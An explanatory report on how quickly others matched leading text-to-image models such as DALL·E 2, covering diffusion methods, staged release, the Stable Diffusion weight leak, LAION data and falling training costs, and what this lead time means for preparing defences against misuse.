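# How long leading labs stay ahead in image generation, and what the time is worth for preparedness

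## DALL·E 2, how it was released, and what lead time means

DALL·E 2 is a text-to-image model, a program that generates pictures from a written description. OpenAI demonstrated it in April 2022, fifteen months after the first DALL·E appeared. Evaluators who compared the two preferred the newer model 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for fit to the caption, according to *DALL·E 2*, the OpenAI page that introduced the model.

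This realism alarmed some outside experts, who expected deceptive photographs and cheaper disinformation. OpenAI responded by keeping the model on its own computers, behind filters, and letting very few people use it. But at the launch, The New York Times (2022) warned in *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* that others "may soon create similar technology" and put it within reach of almost anyone. Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had already built and released a simpler version based on a research paper about the first DALL·E. OpenAI's restrictions would therefore matter until someone else offered a comparable system without them. The value of that time would depend on how much governments and other institutions could get done in it.

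### How the system makes a picture

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns some numbers into others. Its behaviour depends on adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and the code to run it has a working copy of the model.

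DALL·E 2 generates images by diffusion, in a form that goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). The method adds noise to training pictures in steps. Each step multiplies the pixel values by √(1 − β) and adds random noise of variance β, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose in advance for each step (*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, 2026). After enough steps (DALL·E 2 uses a thousand), almost nothing but noise remains. A network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and the step number. Training reduces the difference between that estimate and the noise actually added, an objective described in *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024). To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time, until an image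 is left.

Diffusion alone produces plausible pictures but gives no way to specify in words what they show. The link to language comes from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for captions and one for pictures, which each turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of matching captions and pictures more similar and those of mismatched ones less similar. A picture's embedding captures its content and style but drops most pixel-level detail.

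Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, joined the parts into a chain. A network they call the prior takes the caption and produces a CLIP image embedding, a sort of summary of a picture that does not yet exist. A diffusion decoder turns the embedding into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. In symbols, with *y* for the caption, *z* for the image embedding and *x* for the finished picture:

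P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) · P(*z* | *y*)

The prior supplies the right-hand factor, and the decoder supplies the other. Generating *z* first helped slightly. Human judges preferred small models built this way to a decoder working directly from the text embedding 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% of the time for fit to the caption.

DALL·E 2 did not depend on a large increase in model size, which made it easier for other labs to match. Its decoder had 3.5 billion parameters, the same as GLIDE, OpenAI's previous text-to-image model, and Ramesh told The Next Web that the team had worked on resolution and speed "rather than building a bigger system". Ramesh and colleagues published the model sizes, the number of training steps and the learning rates, and said that the decoder had trained on about 250 million captioned images. They did not publish everything needed to reproduce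 the public service, which ran on a modified version that OpenAI had trained for longer on a larger, filtered dataset.

### A paper, a service, a file

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For lead time, we only need to distinguish between publishing a paper, offering a hosted model and releasing open weights.

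A competent team can learn what to build from a paper, but it still has to find the data, computers and skill, as Dayma did for his simpler version.

People can use a hosted model only through its developer's service. They send a caption to the company's machines and get a picture back, so the company can filter requests, keep records and ban people. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for this arrangement because developers have much less control over the use and modification of software that runs on users' own hardware. Hosting still gives imperfect control, since users can share their passwords, but OpenAI has continued to rely on it. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, a much later hosted model, OpenAI checks the text request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image before showing it.

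Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download. Anyone with a suitable machine can then run the model, train it further, or switch off its filters, and no ban can stop them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this spread irreversible. The only remaining limit is size, because a large model may not run on an ordinary computer.

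OpenAI used all of these routes within fifteen months. It open-sourced CLIP in January 2021, published the DALL·E 2 paper in April 2022, and offered DALL·E 2 itself only as a hosted model.

### The staged release

In a staged release, the developer opens access in steps to learn about risks and give others time to prepare. OpenAI had done this before with the language model GPT-2, releasing it in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

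In February 2022, before the public had heard of DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" it, as Vox reported in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI defines red-teaming as a structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. One of the team's main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. WIRED spoke to roughly half of the team, and a number of them had recommended releasing the model without the ability to generate faces, according to Screenshot's *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images*. OpenAI kept that ability and tried to limit how people used it.

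About 400 people could use the system at launch. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* gives the make-up: 200 employees, a few researchers, ten creative professionals, and 165 "company friends", among them board members, some Microsoft staff, and employees' friends and relatives. OpenAI said it had capped the number so that people could review the images. (A later timeline from OpenAI (2022) mentions only 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, which fits if one leaves out the employees.)

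OpenAI applied some of the safeguards before training. It ran classifiers over the training data to remove graphic violence and sexual content, and set them to catch nearly all of it, accepting many false positives. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. OpenAI reasoned that it could always add images later, whereas removing what a model has already learned is much harder. The filters also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, so OpenAI gave the remaining images different weights in training to restore the balance.

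Other safeguards applied when people used the model. Filters screened prompts but sometimes blocked harmless ones. In the demonstration for The New York Times, they blocked a request for a pig with the head of a sheep, probably because "pig" and "head" together looked like bullying. Each image carried a watermark in the corner. Repeat offenders risked suspension, Michigan Public (2022) reported, and during the research phase each user could make 50 images a day, a cap that OpenAI set to reduce the load on its servers. At first OpenAI only asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, as Jang (2022) described in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*. By July it was rejecting uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

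Jang's update of 18 May also has the best early figures on misuse. Users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and some 450 confirmed violations. The rate is very low, but it comes from hand-picked users who knew that OpenAI was watching, so it is almost no help in predicting what strangers would do with the same model at home.

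From then on OpenAI admitted up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people over the following weeks, giving them some free credits each month and selling more. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). On 3 November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) announced that developers could build the model into their own products.

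OpenAI took just under six months to go from 400 users to open sign-up. This staged release limited who could use DALL·E 2 but did not slow anyone building a similar model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues were eager to release the system "because they were seeing that others were catching up", and OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document that the demonstration might spur others on. When the waiting list ended, Stable Diffusion, a comparable model with open weights, was already available for download.

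### Lead time, preparation time and the gap between them

Lead time is the interval between a leading lab's first demonstration of a capability and the date when a given follower has it too:

*L* = *t*(follower) − *t*(leader)

A follower is any organisation or person who gains the capability after the leader, whether by building, downloading, copying or stealing a model. A customer of the leader's hosted service does not count, because the leader still decides which requests to fulfil.

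The formula has no definite value until someone specifies how good the images must be. Ramesh and colleagues showed people pairs of images from DALL·E 2 and from GLIDE, which OpenAI had described in a paper in December 2021. DALL·E 2 won 48.9% of the comparisons for photorealism (±3.1 points), 45.3% for fit to the caption, and 70.5% for diversity, or how much the images for one caption varied. On an automated measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, it scored 10.39 against GLIDE's 12.24. Counting lead time from April 2022 is therefore right if the threshold is diversity, but if it is photorealism as human judges see it, OpenAI had reached it by December 2021 and its lead over every follower is about four months longer.

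The end date also depends on the threshold. DALL·E 2 had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube, legible lettering, and fine detail in crowded scenes. A follower might match it on portraits long before matching it on any of these, and portrait quality is what matters to someone who wants to fake one.

The value of *L* depends just as much on who is following. Another large lab has the staff, data and money, so when it catches up depends mostly on when it started and how hard it tried. Google was this kind of follower. When such a lab catches up, it adds little to the risk of misuse as long as it keeps its model private, as Google did at first with Imagen.

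A small organisation has to wait for the price to fall or find a cheaper method. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on computing for training and *f* improves over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computation. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can stay in front indefinitely, even if their lead time on any particular capability is short. For preparedness, the lead time on a particular capability is what matters, because a model that can make a convincing fake can still do so after a better model appears.

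A malicious individual with a home computer will seldom train such a model from scratch. They will usually get the capability when somebody publishes or leaks weights that are good enough and small enough to run at home. Cost curves can't predict when that will happen, because it depends on another party's decision. If a small organisation matches the leader and publishes its weights at once, the individual has the same capability within hours, but the wait may be years if every capable organisation keeps its weights private.

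Preparation time, *P*, is the time an institution needs to put a working defence in place, such as a law in force or a usable detector. The shortfall is *P* − *L*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower needs five months to catch up and a legislature needs twenty-four to bring a law into force. The shortfall is nineteen months, during which people can misuse the capability with no such law in force. A detector that takes three months would be ready two months before the follower catches up.

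This assumes that the institution starts work on the day of the demonstration. The shortfall grows by a month for every month it delays, and shrinks by a month for every month of early warning. Early warning was possible for DALL·E 2 because the red team was working on the system in February, about two months before the public saw it. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up channels for large developers to share such information. They argue that the success of any defence depends on the time between a lab's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or careless users.

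*P* also differs between defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts defences by whether they act on the decision to misuse a capability that has already spread, on the harm as it begins, or on the damage afterwards. For faked images, these could be a criminal penalty, a detector on a social network, and a quick way for victims to have pictures taken down. Each takes a different amount of time to put in place, so the same lead time can be ample for the detector but far too short for the penalty.

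## Release records: how soon others matched the leader

The simplest way to estimate *L* is to subtract one release date from another. The table below gives the resulting intervals for the text-to-image models of 2021 to 2023. Each interval starts on the day a lab demonstrated the system listed in the third column. Where an end date gives only the month, the interval runs to the middle of that month.

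| Date | System and developer | Counted from | Days | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | DALL·E (OpenAI) | – | – | Sample images |
| April 2021 | VQGAN-CLIP (Katherine Crowson and others) | DALL·E | about 100 | Code that runs on released models |
| 26 May 2021 | CogView (Tsinghua University) | DALL·E | 141 | Paper, then weights |
| July 2021 | DALL·E Mini (Boris Dayma and others) | DALL·E | about 190 | Open weights |
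| 2 November 2021 | ruDALL-E (Sber) | DALL·E | 301 | Open weights |
| December 2021 | minDALL-E (Kakao Brain) | DALL·E | about 345 | Open weights |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | – | – | Waiting list |
| 23 May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | DALL·E 2 | 47 | Paper only |
| 12 July 2022 | Midjourney, open beta | DALL·E 2 | 97 | Hosted model |
| about 19 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, leak | DALL·E 2 | 135 | Weights, unofficially |
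| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, release (Stability AI and partners) | DALL·E 2 | 138 | Open weights |
| December 2022 | Karlo (Kakao Brain) | DALL·E 2 | about 250 | Open weights |
| 28 April 2023 | DeepFloyd IF (Stability AI) | Imagen | 340 | Open weights for research |

The 2021 rows suggest a lead of three to eleven months, but probably none of those systems matched the first DALL·E. OpenAI's model had 12 billion parameters, while CogView had 4 billion, minDALL-E 1.3 billion and DALL·E Mini about 0.4 billion. CogView's developers reported a better automated score than DALL·E's, but on blurred pictures, and outsiders could not run a full comparison. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *VQGAN-CLIP* that they had asked to study DALL·E and the full version of GLIDE, and that the developers had refused.

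Crowson and her colleagues had to compare their system, VQGAN-CLIP, with models that anyone could download. They trained no new model for it, but had a program adjust the input to a released image generator 400 times, each time bringing the picture closer to the caption as CLIP measures it. People rated how well each system's pictures fitted 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, minDALL-E 2.7, and two small GLIDE models that OpenAI had released 3.3 and 2.3. The researchers chose the prompts themselves and were not mainly aiming for photorealism, so the scores are weak evidence of who could fake a photograph.

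Popularity is a poor sign that a follower has caught up. DALL·E Mini became famous in June 2022, almost a year after its first release. People were making up to 50 million images a day with it, whereas DALL·E 2's users had made about 3 million in six weeks, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2*. DALL·E Mini's pictures didn't look like photographs, but people used it because anyone could, while DALL·E 2 had a waiting list.

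Imagen has a much better claim to parity. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported that Imagen scored 7.27 on a measure of distance from real photographs, against 10.39 for DALL·E 2 (lower is better). They also wrote 200 difficult prompts, including some that tested unusual combinations, counting and lettering, and showed raters sets of images from both models. The raters preferred Imagen for image quality and for fit to the text, though Google's own team ran the comparison. Imagen was weaker on people, which would matter to someone trying to fake a picture of a person. When raters had to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph, they picked Imagen's about 39% of the time overall and about 44% when the captions mentioned no people.

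Google did not release the code or a demo, citing concerns about harassment, misinformation and the contents of its training data. OpenAI led Google by at most 47 days, but no one outside Google could use Google's model to catch up.

Midjourney opened its hosted model to the public in July. The Decoder judged in *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) that Midjourney could draw famous people, which DALL·E 2 did not allow, but fell short of Stable Diffusion's combination of quality and variety. Midjourney's row therefore records when a rival service opened, and it is arguable whether that service matched the leader.

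### The leak and release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was the first model roughly comparable to DALL·E 2 that people could run at home. Patrick Esser of Runway, a video software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project. Stability AI, a startup founded in 2020, supplied the computing power.

The Stable Diffusion team released the model in steps, as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2, but the steps took days. When the team announced access for researchers on 10 August, the date of Kirn's (2022) article *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Researchers could apply for the weights, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face would host. Around 19 August, someone posted the weights online for anyone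 to download. The official release followed on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), published that day.

The leak made the file public only about three days early. It matters more that the application form had limited access for only about nine days. Once a developer sends a file to many people, any one of them can make it public.

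The official version came with a licence that forbade certain uses and a filter that removed some outputs. Stability AI told users in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could "readily" adjust the filter's settings, and people soon built versions without the filter, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The weights took up 4.2 gigabytes, about as much as a film, and the model ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The release advanced several followers at once, with Midjourney's new beta and the art site NightCafe both building the model into their services within about a week, according to *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*.

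### Was it a copy of DALL·E 2?

Stable Diffusion was released for free within five months of OpenAI's demonstration of DALL·E 2. The timing seems to fit some critics' claim that it was a copycat, but its central method is older than the demonstration. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published the method in December 2021, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

Their starting point was that most of the data in a picture is detail that people barely notice, and that a diffusion model working on pixels spends a great deal of computation on it. So they split the work between two networks. An autoencoder learns to compress a picture *x* into a smaller grid of numbers *z*, called a latent, and to restore it:

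*z* = *E*(*x*),  *x̃* = *D*(*z*)

Here *E* is the encoder, *D* the decoder and *x̃* a close copy of the original. A diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the latents. Its objective is the one that Ho, Jain and Abbeel used for pixels, with the latent in place of the picture. In symbols, training reduces the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, *y*)‖²

where ε is the noise added, *z*ₜ the noisy latent at step *t*, *y* the caption, and ε_θ the network's estimate of the noise. To make a new picture, the program denoises a random latent and runs the decoder once. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32, so the diffusion model has 64 times fewer positions to process at every step.

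Rombach and colleagues tested how much to compress images. They trained models with compression factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32, each with the same number of parameters and training steps and on a single graphics chip. Training was slow with little or no compression, and at a factor of 32 the autoencoder discarded too much information to produce good pictures. Factors of 4 to 16 worked well. After 2 million steps, the model with a factor of 8 scored 38 points better than the pixel model on a measure of distance from real photographs. This gain in efficiency was most useful to people with little computing power.

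They also trained a text-to-image version with 1.45 billion parameters. It scored 12.63 on the same measure, according to a later revision of the paper, against 12.24 for GLIDE. The weights were public in April 2022, as the project's release notes on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, confirm. So in the month when OpenAI demonstrated DALL·E 2, anyone could download a model that came close to OpenAI's previous one on an automated score. (Saharia and colleagues warn that this score does not fully track what people see, and their raters strongly preferred Imagen to latent diffusion.)

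OpenAI's work did have some influence. Stability AI's launch announcement credits "insights" from DALL·E 2 and Imagen, among others. In one clear borrowing, the team followed Google's Imagen paper by using a ready-made text encoder and leaving its weights unchanged during training, though the encoder they chose was OpenAI's CLIP. They did not adopt DALL·E 2's prior, the network that turns a caption into an image embedding before image generation begins. The DALL·E 2 demonstration may also have made the team hurry or attracted help, but release dates cannot show whether it did. ActuIA, a French trade publication, dates the training to June 2022, two months after the demonstration.

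Karlo and DeepFloyd IF were closer to copies. Kakao Brain rebuilt DALL·E 2's prior and decoder for Karlo, and the DeepFloyd team followed Imagen's design. Karlo took about 250 days and DeepFloyd IF about 340, both far longer than Stable Diffusion. With Stable Diffusion already available, neither team had much reason to rush, so these figures may overstate how long copying takes. Even so, OpenAI's lead ended when it did because another group had been working in parallel.

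For an individual who can't train a model, the lead time is

*L* = min over *j* of (*b*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ) − *t*(leader)

where *b*ⱼ is the date on which developer *j* has a good enough model and *d*ⱼ is the delay before its weights get out, by choice or by leak. For a developer who never loses or publishes the weights, *d*ⱼ is infinite. OpenAI controlled the delay for DALL·E 2 and Google controlled it for Imagen, and both kept their weights private. That made no difference to the date, because the minimum depends on whichever capable developer lets go first.

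A column in the Taipei Times (2022) argued that if Stability AI had not released a tool like Stable Diffusion, someone else would have. As a rough check, the next comparable open model in the table is Karlo, released about 115 days after Stable Diffusion. DeepFloyd IF doesn't count, because Stability AI was behind it too. By this estimate, Mostaque's decision gave the world about four months less to prepare. The true figure could be smaller if other teams dropped their plans once Stable Diffusion was out, or larger if its success encouraged Kakao Brain to publish Karlo. Even if someone else would have released a similar tool, the delay could have helped anyone building a detector.

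### Why the interval was so short

Other teams could learn the methods from published papers, which covered the diffusion technique, CLIP, GLIDE, latent diffusion and Imagen, often with model sizes and training settings. They still needed training images, and collecting those could easily have taken longer than the whole interval between the leader's release and the first match.

LAION, a non-profit group that grew out of an online community, removed this obstacle. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group collected images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It chose images with alternative text, the short description that appears when a picture fails to load, and used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image fitted its text. It dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. That removed about 90% of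 some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English captions. OpenAI had trained DALL·E 2's decoder on about 250 million images. LAION publishes links and captions, and users download the pictures themselves.

Collecting the data was cheap but slow. The group used roughly 300 small cloud machines, each able to process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links take between 116 and 174 days. A follower who started collecting on the day of the DALL·E 2 demonstration would have spent most or all of the 138 days on data alone. The Stable Diffusion team could start training instead. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 237,000 steps on LAION's English pairs at low resolution, then 194,000 at 512 by 512 pixels on a set of 170 million larger images. Google also took about 400 million of Imagen's 860 million training pairs from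 an earlier LAION release.

OpenAI had made this possible by releasing CLIP in January 2021. Schuhmann and colleagues thank the company for CLIP, without which they could not have filtered the data this way. Stable Diffusion also used CLIP as its text encoder, and VQGAN-CLIP used it to guide image generation. Sharing CLIP probably shortened OpenAI's lead more than withholding DALL·E 2 lengthened it. But CLIP labels and compares pictures rather than generating them, so it would have taken unusual foresight to treat it as the risky release.

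Withholding CLIP might not have delayed others for long either. Schuhmann and colleagues trained their own versions from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, the same number OpenAI used. On the ImageNet test, the largest of these got 72.8% right without special training for the test, against 75.6% for OpenAI's. A version trained on 2 billion pairs reached 75.2%. On a harder set of photographs taken in people's homes, the 400-million-pair version was 9.1 points behind OpenAI's and the 2-billion-pair version was 3.6 points behind. Whether they had reproduced CLIP therefore depends on the test, as it does with image generators. They also used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

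Few of these people owned the computers they used. LAION's researchers trained their CLIP copies on a publicly funded German supercomputer. The academics behind latent diffusion thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation" in the project notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion* entry. Stability AI had a cluster of 4,000 high-end chips in Amazon's cloud. CSET estimated that the training run used more than 250 chips for about a month, which a small company could afford to rent. A university group with a good method could therefore start without spending the years it might take to get a machine of that size.

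Investors' enthusiasm explains less of the interval than one might expect. Before the release, Stability AI drew on Mostaque's private fortune, according to The Decoder. The $101 million funding round reported by VentureBeat came afterwards, and Mostaque told Sifted, a European business publication, that it had taken "like six days". The round came too late to pay for the first model, though it could pay for the next ones. It also changed other developers' incentives by showing that giving a model away could attract capital.

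### The routes by which models spread

Image generation can be compared with other fields using five cases that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compiled in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They estimated how long each capability took to spread. The table's last column adds the main route by which it spread.

| Leader | Follower | Time to proliferate | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia, realistic faces) | Anyone who downloaded it | Immediate | Open release |
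| LLaMA (Meta, language) | Anyone who downloaded it | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, language) | Alpaca (Stanford) | About 3 months | Training on another model's outputs |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, language) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | Independent building |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Independent building, then open release |

Anderljung and colleagues estimate that when developers keep a model behind a service, others commonly reproduce or improve on the newly announced result within one to two years. DALL·E 2 lost its lead much faster, as Imagen matched it in 47 days and Stable Diffusion in 138. The estimate covers AI in general, including language models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, while Stable Diffusion cost a small fraction of that.

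How fast a capability spreads depends heavily on how others get it. Building a model independently takes months or years and gives the capability only to the team that builds it, while an open release gives it to everyone at once. The "immediate" entry for StyleGAN counts from Nvidia's release of the model in February 2019. Nvidia had published the research in December 2018, so the interval was about two months by the definition of lead time used here.

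A leak works like an open release that the developer did not choose. Meta let researchers apply for LLaMA's weights, and within a week several users had posted them online. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked after about nine days under a similar arrangement. Two cases are too few for an average, but both suggest that screening applicants for a downloadable file delays its spread by days. Theft from the developer's own computers could be faster still. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model can be stolen before it is deployed. In that case *L* would be negative, because the follower would have the capability before the public knew it existed. If nobody detected the theft, there would also be no date to record.

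Training on another model's outputs doesn't require that model's weights or training data. Stanford researchers collected sample answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models and used them to fine-tune LLaMA, all for less than $600. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They were trying to recreate ChatGPT but arguably fell short. The low price depended on Meta having already paid to train LLaMA.

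A staged release can slow followers who want to copy an image model by training on its outputs, because it limits how many they can collect. In April 2022 about 400 people could use DALL·E 2, and a cap of 50 images a day each limited them to 20,000 a day in total. At that rate, it would take 34 years to collect 250 million images, the number OpenAI had trained on. By late September users were making over 2 million a day, enough to reach that total in about four months. Fine-tuning can require only a few thousand images, but the follower needs a good open model to start from. Stable Diffusion became that model, and late in 2022 a company called PromptHero published Openjourney, a version fine-tuned on Midjourney's images. A staged release loses most of its effect on this kind of copying once somebody else publishes a strong base model.

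### Hidden dates and selected cases

The GPT-3 row shows how much an interval can depend on information that outsiders get late, if ever. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, nineteen months after GPT-3. Its documentation later indicated that the model had existed since December 2020, so Anderljung and colleagues put the interval at seven months. For a year, anyone tracking announcements would have thought OpenAI was still ahead of DeepMind.

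DALL·E 2 was also in use before its public date. OpenAI's red team was using it in February 2022, so counting from then adds about two months to each interval the table measures from DALL·E 2. Outsiders can't tell from Google's paper when Imagen first worked. Public dates can therefore make a lead look longer or shorter than it was, depending on which lab waited longer to announce its model. They also make forecasting hard. In the summer of 2022, The Algorithmic Bridge expected that DALL·E 2, once open to paying customers, would probably dominate for a few months until a collaborative open project caught up. OpenAI began its paid beta on 20 July, and Stable Diffusion's weights were public 33 days later.

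Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples are "not necessarily typical". The examples were probably matched faster than usual, because a capability is listed only if somebody reproduced it. Capabilities that nobody has matched have no second date, so the list omits long leads. The image table has the same bias. It leaves out failed projects and treats several systems as equal in quality because they have a similar purpose.

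The rows are also less independent than they look. VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion both used CLIP, Imagen and Stable Diffusion both used LAION's data, and Stability AI backed both Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF. If OpenAI had kept CLIP private, or LAION had never formed, several of the intervals might all have been longer. The table's ten followers therefore provide far fewer than ten separate measurements. The table has only one measurement of how long a person with a home computer had to wait for something comparable to DALL·E 2.

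## Cost calculations: who can afford to build and run such a model

Stable Diffusion's release date shows when one team came close to DALL·E 2, but not how many other teams could have done the same. That number depends largely on money. A developer pays once to train a model, while a user needs a machine that can hold the finished weights and pays a little for each picture.

### How to price a training run

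The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

*C* = *n* × *h* × *r*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *h* is the number of hours each one runs, and *r* is the hourly rent per chip. Multiplying *n* by *h* gives the chip-hours.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said that training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, at a market price of $600,000 (The Decoder, *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*). That is about 24 days of training at $4 per chip-hour.

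Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 200,000 A100-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third more than for version 1. (The entry's heading still refers to version 1, but other researchers use the same number for 2.1.) At $4 an hour, this would cost $800,000. The startup Mosaic assumed a rent of $2 an hour when it retrained Stable Diffusion 2, according to its project notes on Ecosyste.ms. At that rate, 2.1 would cost $400,000. Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) assumed $1.50 in *Stretching Each Dollar*, which would lower the cost to $300,000. At these lower rates, 2.1 can look cheaper than version 1, with its well-known $600,000 figure, even though it took more computing.

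Even the $600,000 figure is uncertain. In *Import AI 328*, Clark (2023) also cites Mostaque but puts the original cost at around $300,000. Chip-hours are a better basis for comparison than dollars, as long as the chips are similar.

### The falling price of 2022 quality

Clark reports that Mosaic trained its own Stable Diffusion for $160,000 a few months after the original, and for under $50,000 by May 2023. Part of the saving came from compressing all the training pictures in advance, so the chips didn't have to repeat that work during training.

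In *PIXART-α*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) cut the cost further by splitting training into three stages. They started with a network trained to draw the object categories in ImageNet, which had already learned roughly what natural pictures look like. They then taught it to connect words with pictures, using 10 million images and detailed captions written by LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. These captions averaged 29 nouns, against 6 for the web captions in LAION's data, so the network could learn more from every example. Finally, they trained it on 14 million attractive pictures at increasing resolution.

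Training *PixArt-α* took the equivalent of 753 A100-days, or about 18,000 A100-hours, which is 12% of what Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed. Chen and colleagues put the cost at $28,400, against $320,000 for Stable Diffusion. (The conference version of the paper gives 675 days and $26,000.) The dollar comparison slightly favors PixArt-α, because it works out to $1.57 per A100-hour for that model and $2.13 for Stable Diffusion. The lower rate is probably due to Chen and colleagues training on older, cheaper chips and converting the hours.

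PixArt-α's pictures were closer to real photographs than DALL·E 2's, with a measured distance of 7.32 against 10.39. The team had 50 people rank pictures made from 300 prompts, and these raters preferred PixArt-α for both quality and fit to the prompt. The model still had trouble with hands, lettering and drawing the right number of objects.

DALL·E 2's own training cost is much less certain. Chen and colleagues list it as $2.14 million, based on 41,667 A100-days. That equals a million A100-hours, the figure Mostaque had guessed on Twitter in July 2022, so the estimate probably comes from a rival's rough guess.

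### The $1,890 experiment

Sehwag and colleagues went much further. Their model is a transformer, a type of network that cuts each compressed picture into small squares called patches and processes them as a sequence. The cost of training it is roughly proportional to

*M* × *N* × *S*

where *M* is the number of pictures processed, *N* the number of parameters and *S* the number of patches per picture. They wanted a large network and a long training run, so they reduced *S*.

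The simple way to do this is to hide most of the patches at random. A 256 by 256 pixel picture gives 256 patches, and hiding 75% of them leaves 64. But the network then learns nothing about what was in the 192 hidden patches. In a small test, this increased the distance between generated and real pictures from 3.79 to 16.5.

Their solution was to hide the patches later. A small network called a patch-mixer first processes all 256 patches and lets each one absorb information about the rest. Only then does the program drop 75% of them and pass the remainder to the large network, which does most of the work. The 64 surviving patches now carry some information about the whole picture. Leaving out the caption and the noise level, training reduces the average of

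‖*F*(*M*_φ(*x* + ε) ⊙ (1 − *m*)) − *x* ⊙ (1 − *m*)‖²

where *x* is the compressed picture, ε the added noise, *M*_φ the patch-mixer and *F* the large network. The mask *m* is 1 for a dropped patch and 0 for the others, so multiplying by (1 − *m*) removes the dropped patches from both sides. In the same small test, this method scored 5.03, close to the result without any masking, and the mixer had less than a tenth of the large network's parameters.

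A smaller network would also have saved money, so Sehwag and colleagues compared one with the large masked network, using the same amount of computation for each. With 75% of patches hidden, the large network did better on all three of their measures. With 87.5% hidden, it did worse on two of the three, so they hid no more than 75%.

The main run used 22 million real images from public datasets and 15 million made by earlier image generators. Most of the training used masking, but a brief final stage did not, because the finished model processes every patch when it generates an image. The run took 2.6 days on one machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. At $30 an hour for the machine, it cost $1,890.

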